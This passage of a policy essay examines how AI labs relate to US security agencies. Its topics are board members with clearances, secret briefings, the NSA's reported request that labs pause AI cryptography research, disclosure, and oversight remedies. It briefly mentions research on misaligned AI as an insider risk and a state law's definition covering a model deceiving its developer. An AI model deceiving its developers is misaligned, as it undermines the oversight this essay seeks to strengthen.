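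Many of the former officials were also out of favour with the Trump administration. Cohen, Fonzone and Jill Hruby had served under Biden, and Tester is a Democrat. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and former Biden officials were unlikely to change his mind. Under a president who trusted them, the same advisers might have been able to settle the dispute informally, or might have urged Anthropic more strongly to accept the Pentagon's terms.

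Public disputes are also a biased sample. If former officials are good at settling disputes, most of the ones they settle will never reach a court or a newspaper. There would be no public record if a lab quietly dropped a restriction at an adviser's suggestion, or if an agency quietly withdrew a demand.

Driscoll's move to OpenAI suggests that a former official does not necessarily represent the government as a whole. He was still secretary of the Army when the Pentagon ordered its branches to remove Claude. Hegseth had imposed the ban, and given the tensions between the two men, hiring Driscoll was unlikely to please him. But Driscoll went to law school with Vice President JD Vance, Constantin notes, so he may have better access to the White House than to Hegseth. Wiles's approval of deliveries to the NSA shows that the White House and Hegseth can want different things. A company that hires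 a former official takes on that person's friends and enemies, and both can change with the next election or resignation.

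## Secrecy and accountability to the public

Most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon comes from the lawsuits. A company on good terms with an agency rarely has to explain its work for that agency in court, and if the work is classified, many of the company's own employees and directors may not know about it either.

### How secrecy enters a company

AI labs take on government secrets mainly through contracts. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models now run on the Pentagon's classified networks, at the levels it calls IL6 and IL7. Before a company can do classified work, the government has to grant it a facility clearance, and a senior manager and a security officer need personal clearances at the same level. The board can then pass a resolution that excludes its other directors from classified information.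 This is lawful and routine among defence contractors, but it leaves a board responsible for work that most of its members may not hear about.

Security clearances also divide a company's own staff, which is why six senators asked OpenAI how an engineer with a clearance could report misuse to executives who lack one.

Former officials also remain subject to prepublication review. People who have had access to the most sensitive intelligence agree to submit any writing that might draw on it to their old agency, for the rest of their lives. This covers memoirs, opinion articles and even novels. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book about the fall of Saigon because he had not submitted it for review, although the government did not argue that the book contained secrets. Five former officials later sued, arguing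 that the reviews were slow and arbitrary, but a federal appeals court rejected their challenge in 2021.

The standard agreement covers anything written for people without the right access, not only published work. If a former NSA director drew on secret material in a memo to fellow board members about how foreign services attack AI labs, he might have to show it to the NSA first. Reviews can take weeks, but the board may need the memo within days. He can still speak from public sources and general experience, but his colleagues cannot tell how much he is leaving out.

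### A risk that only one member may hear about

Suppose a lab's four-member safety committee must decide whether to release a model. Two days before the decision, an intelligence agency briefs the only member with the right clearance. The agency has learned that a foreign service used the lab's previous model to plan sabotage of water-treatment plants, and it thinks the new model would be more useful for this. The information comes from a human source, and a careless remark could expose them. The member recommends a three-month delay but cannot tell the rest of the committee why.

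The other three members may ask anything, though the briefed member can answer only some questions. They could ask whether restricting one feature would be enough, how confident the agency is, and whether it will write an unclassified summary. They could also ask the agency to let a second member hear the briefing, since US agencies have sometimes given company executives access to classified information for a single meeting. The lab's engineers could test the model on industrial control systems without knowing the reason, but the agency would have to agree, because the choice of test might reveal part of that reason.

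If the cleared member used to run that agency, the committee is relying on someone who knows how to question an intelligence briefing but may trust the agency more than an outsider would. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, board committees and carefully chosen experts. An unexplained warning from a fellow director does not clearly qualify, so the other three members would be wise to insist on something in writing that they can read.

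The minutes can record that the member received a classified briefing, what the member recommended, what the others asked and how each person voted. They can name the agency if its involvement isn't secret. Any classified reasons belong in a separate record at an approved site, where most future directors could not read them. If the ordinary minutes give only "national security" as the reason, later readers can't judge whether the delay was sensible.

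Shareholders would probably learn only that the model was late. Delaware law lets them inspect minutes for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, but gives them no right to classified information. At OpenAI they would face another obstacle, because the safety committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation, which has no shareholders. A listed company may keep quiet about the briefing as long as it doesn't mislead investors by blaming the delay on a chip shortage.

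### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Cryptography protects bank logins, private messages and software updates. In July 2026 Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, and it published the details. Neither attack affected a system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

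The labs handled their next findings differently. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about "what to disclose and when". They withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

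Three days earlier, the government had given two different impressions of the threat. In a press release for operators of the most sensitive government systems, the NSA described "a significant threat" and told them to speed up their move to post-quantum methods at once. The same day, the NSA and two other cyber offices said jointly that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true of a danger that is serious but some way off. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The best public clue was technical guidance in which the NSA told operators to remove several methods, including some that websites commonly use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

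All of that is on the record, but whether the government also tried to stop the research is less certain. On 6 December VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that private talks had been under way since the summer, that Google had made similar but smaller advances, and that the administration had asked the labs to pause this work. He did not know whether all of them had paused. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, attributed the request to the NSA. The agency was also considering security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work and limits on what commercial AI users could do, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

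The NSA responded on 8 December that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It described its work with the labs as a joint defence against foreign spies. But as DiMolfetta (2026) pointed out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, the agency did not say whether it had asked the labs to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The denial does not rule out such a request, because an agency could ask for a pause in one line of research and still believe that it wasn't slowing technology down.

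If the NSA did ask, the labs may have been free to refuse. Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A discovery that a lab makes with its own money and computers can't normally be classified, although the government's own analysis of it can be. There is a precedent for a voluntary arrangement. In 1981, when the NSA was worried about academic work on cryptography, a study group set up by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publishing.

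VandeHei also claimed that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", though he named none. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, outsiders can no longer tell whether a lab's safety committee or the government delayed a model.

There is no public evidence that former officials at the labs played any part, though Paul Nakasone at OpenAI and Dave Luber at Anthropic would have been obvious people to consult. VandeHei reported that the companies took their findings to the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both official channels.

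### Whether the labs should have said more

The argument for withholding the methods is strong. An attacker could use a published method immediately, while organisations need years to replace their cryptography. The NSA warned that some hardware may be impossible to update after purchase, and that adversaries already store encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. VandeHei reported that the labs had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. A hostile state with a capable model might therefore need little more than a hint about where to look.

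Supporters of withholding can add that the public already has the most useful advice, which is to move to the post-quantum standards. A hospital can follow it without knowing how the attack works. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to make the move themselves in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) argues for more disclosure. NIST, which sets civilian cryptography standards, named no affected algorithms. Academic cryptographers were mostly silent, and Soghoian understood that those who knew the details had sworn secrecy and would lose access to the findings if they spoke. With so little public information, people guessed. The head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both of the main kinds of web encryption were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely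 used cryptographic software, studied the NSA's guidance and inferred that the problem might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, which many websites rely on.

The silence also did harm. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, and a US official felt the need to say that people "don't need to hoard food", according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Soghoian worries more that organisations will rush the upgrade, which costs more than a planned one and can take important systems offline. If they knew which algorithms were weak, they could replace those first.

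Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the result. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains how checking worked in July. For a complete attack like the one on HAWK, a researcher can share the code and anyone can confirm that it recovers the keys. A subtler result may need a computer-checked proof, and experts still have to confirm that the theorem means what the researchers think it means. In December outsiders could do neither, so they had to trust the labs, which benefit from a reputation for powerful models, and the NSA, which breaks codes as well as making them.

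Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. He has no evidence that it did, and only people with access to the agency's secrets could answer that question. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal security flaws, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but he argues that it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

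The reasons for hiding the methods apply less strongly to the names of the algorithms, since an expert had already made an educated guess based on the NSA's own guidance. The labs' argument for continuing the research also weakens their case for long secrecy. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If so, secrecy offers protection for only a limited time. Security researchers who report a flaw privately often set a date for publishing it, typically after 90 days. Ninety days would be far too short here, but the joint statement gave no date.

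### Who can check a secret arrangement

Suppose an agency asks a lab to stop a line of research, and the lab agrees.

| Who could check | What they can reach | Where they stop |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's intelligence committees | Secret briefings and records; testimony from company executives, by subpoena if necessary | Members generally may not tell the public what they learn, and an informal request may never reach them |
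| Inspectors general | An agency's staff and classified files; contractors' records | The defense secretary can block some inquiries into intelligence matters, though Congress has to hear of it |
| Courts | Evidence from both sides of a genuine legal dispute | The government can claim the state secrets privilege, and outsiders often cannot prove that the arrangement harmed them |
| Freedom-of-information requests | Federal agencies' records | The law exempts classified records and does not cover companies |
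| Securities filings | A listed company's major contracts and risks | Companies may leave out classified information |
| Outside auditors | Accounts or safety practices, depending on the job | They need clearances to examine classified work |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety plans; reports of serious incidents within 15 days | Companies may remove details to protect national security |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety plans; reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | It gives the state no power to demand federal secrets |
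| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Independent yearly audits of the largest developers, starting in 2028 | State auditors have no right to classified information either |

The congressional committees have the best access. The law requires the president to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. An agency could argue, though, that asking a lab to pause its research is cybersecurity advice and not an intelligence activity, in which case the committees would have to know enough to ask about the request.

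An inspector general can investigate without being asked and can interview the officials who made the request. Inspectors general oversee government agencies, however, so they could establish whether the NSA exceeded its authority but not whether the lab's directors did their job. Their jobs have also been less secure since President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025.

Freedom-of-information requests are the least effective way to scrutinize the NSA. In 2010 Google revealed that hackers in China had broken into its systems, and newspapers reported that Google had asked the NSA for help. The privacy group EPIC requested any records of their cooperation. The agency refused to confirm or deny that it had any, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2012. A reporter who asked for the NSA's messages to OpenAI or Anthropic about cryptography would probably get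 the same answer.

Securities law requires listed companies to keep accurate books, but it excuses a company where it acts on a written national-security directive from the head of an agency, issued under the president's authority. Each directive expires after a year unless the agency renews it, and agencies must send the intelligence committees an annual summary. Anthropic listed its shares while the talks about cryptography were still secret. The weaknesses were in the internet's cryptography and not in Anthropic's products, so this timing does not show that its filings were defective. But investors could not judge for themselves whether the findings mattered to the company's value.

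The state laws would probably not have covered the cryptography findings. California's definition of a serious incident includes, for example, a theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A model finding a mathematical weakness during a test, with nobody hurt, does not seem to qualify. California also excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Its redaction rules are more useful because they require a company that removes something from a published document to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years.

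New York sets a shorter deadline for reports and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, The Paypers reported in November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July that Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits. An auditor there could ask how a lab decides whether to release a model. If part of the answer was classified, the auditor could report that, and the public would at least know that a secret exists.

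### Treating labs as defence contractors

Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that AI companies handle technology vital to defence without the security and oversight people would expect of defence contractors. Ibrahim also suspects that some labs may not want to follow the same rules (Marketplace, *AI labs are becoming espionage targets*, 2026).

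Companies that do classified work must already run insider-threat programmes, report suspicious foreign contacts and disclose foreign ownership. On many contracts, government auditors can also examine the costs these companies charge. A lab with a classified contract has to meet the security rules for that part of its business, but most of its research falls outside it. Ibrahim's argument is strongest for this other research, because a model can matter to national security long before an agency buys it.

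Most of those rules, however, protect secrets and do little to inform the public. If the government required clearances for cryptography research, as it was reportedly considering, fewer people could do the work and even fewer could discuss it. Many of the labs' foreign researchers would be excluded. Spending audits would also reveal little about an arrangement in which no money changed hands. Congress could require AI companies to report and submit to inspection, as contractors do, without classifying research that the companies pay for themselves.

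### Remedies

The simplest improvement would be for AI labs to publish summaries of their government contracts. The Pentagon already announces its larger unclassified contracts, usually in a paragraph about price and place of work. A lab's summary could add which agencies may use its models, which uses the contract forbids, and whether the lab can check that these limits are followed. A summary of OpenAI's February agreement could have shown whether it excluded the NSA. Adversaries would learn a little from such summaries, but less than they learn from the companies' publicity.

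Contract summaries would not have helped in December, because nobody has reported that the labs' dealings with the NSA over cryptography involved a contract. In such cases, a lab could publish, after a delay of perhaps a year, how many times an agency had asked it to delay or change a model or to withhold research, and how often it had agreed. These counts would not reveal what any request was about.

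Publishing recusal records would also take little effort. Paul Christiano, the OpenAI director who also advised the Commerce Department, had agreed to stay out of government work related to OpenAI. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reportedly received the labs' findings. There is no sign that he did anything improper, but a public record could show whether he also stayed out of the center's work on Anthropic's findings. Such a record works only if the company decides in advance which subjects require recusal.

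Outside reviewers with security clearances could do more, since they could see the secret itself. Since 2015, the court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance has been able to appoint cleared outside lawyers to argue for privacy in cases that the public never hears about. A similar panel of cryptographers could have examined the December findings and told the public which algorithms to replace first. It would be difficult to keep reviewers independent, because the agency that grants their clearances can also withdraw them. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board lost its quorum in January 2025, after Trump removed its three Democratic members. Reviewers would need fixed terms and the right to publish an unclassified summary, including any disagreements.

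Employees are the most likely to notice a bad arrangement, but they need a lawful way to report it. California law protects some lab employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, but it does not permit them to give state officials classified information. Someone who works on an intelligence contract can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who can pass it to the congressional committees. Federal law forbids retaliation against such contractors, though they generally cannot sue over it in an ordinary court. Labs could tell their cleared staff whom to contact, but Congress would have to provide a better remedy for people who lose their jobs for reporting.

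A director with experience in civil liberties would ask different questions. Someone who has litigated against the NSA knows how agencies use words such as "incidental" and "lawful", and might ask what a proposed arrangement would permit under a less scrupulous official. But that director, like anyone else, would need a security clearance to attend classified briefings. The government could refuse to grant one, and even a director who had clearance could not warn the public about what they heard.

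The appointment would therefore help most if the director served alongside a former intelligence official and both held clearances. On the four-member committee deciding about the water-treatment plants, the two could question the agency together. The other members would still not know the reason for a delay, but they could trust a recommendation more if it came from two people they would normally expect to disagree.
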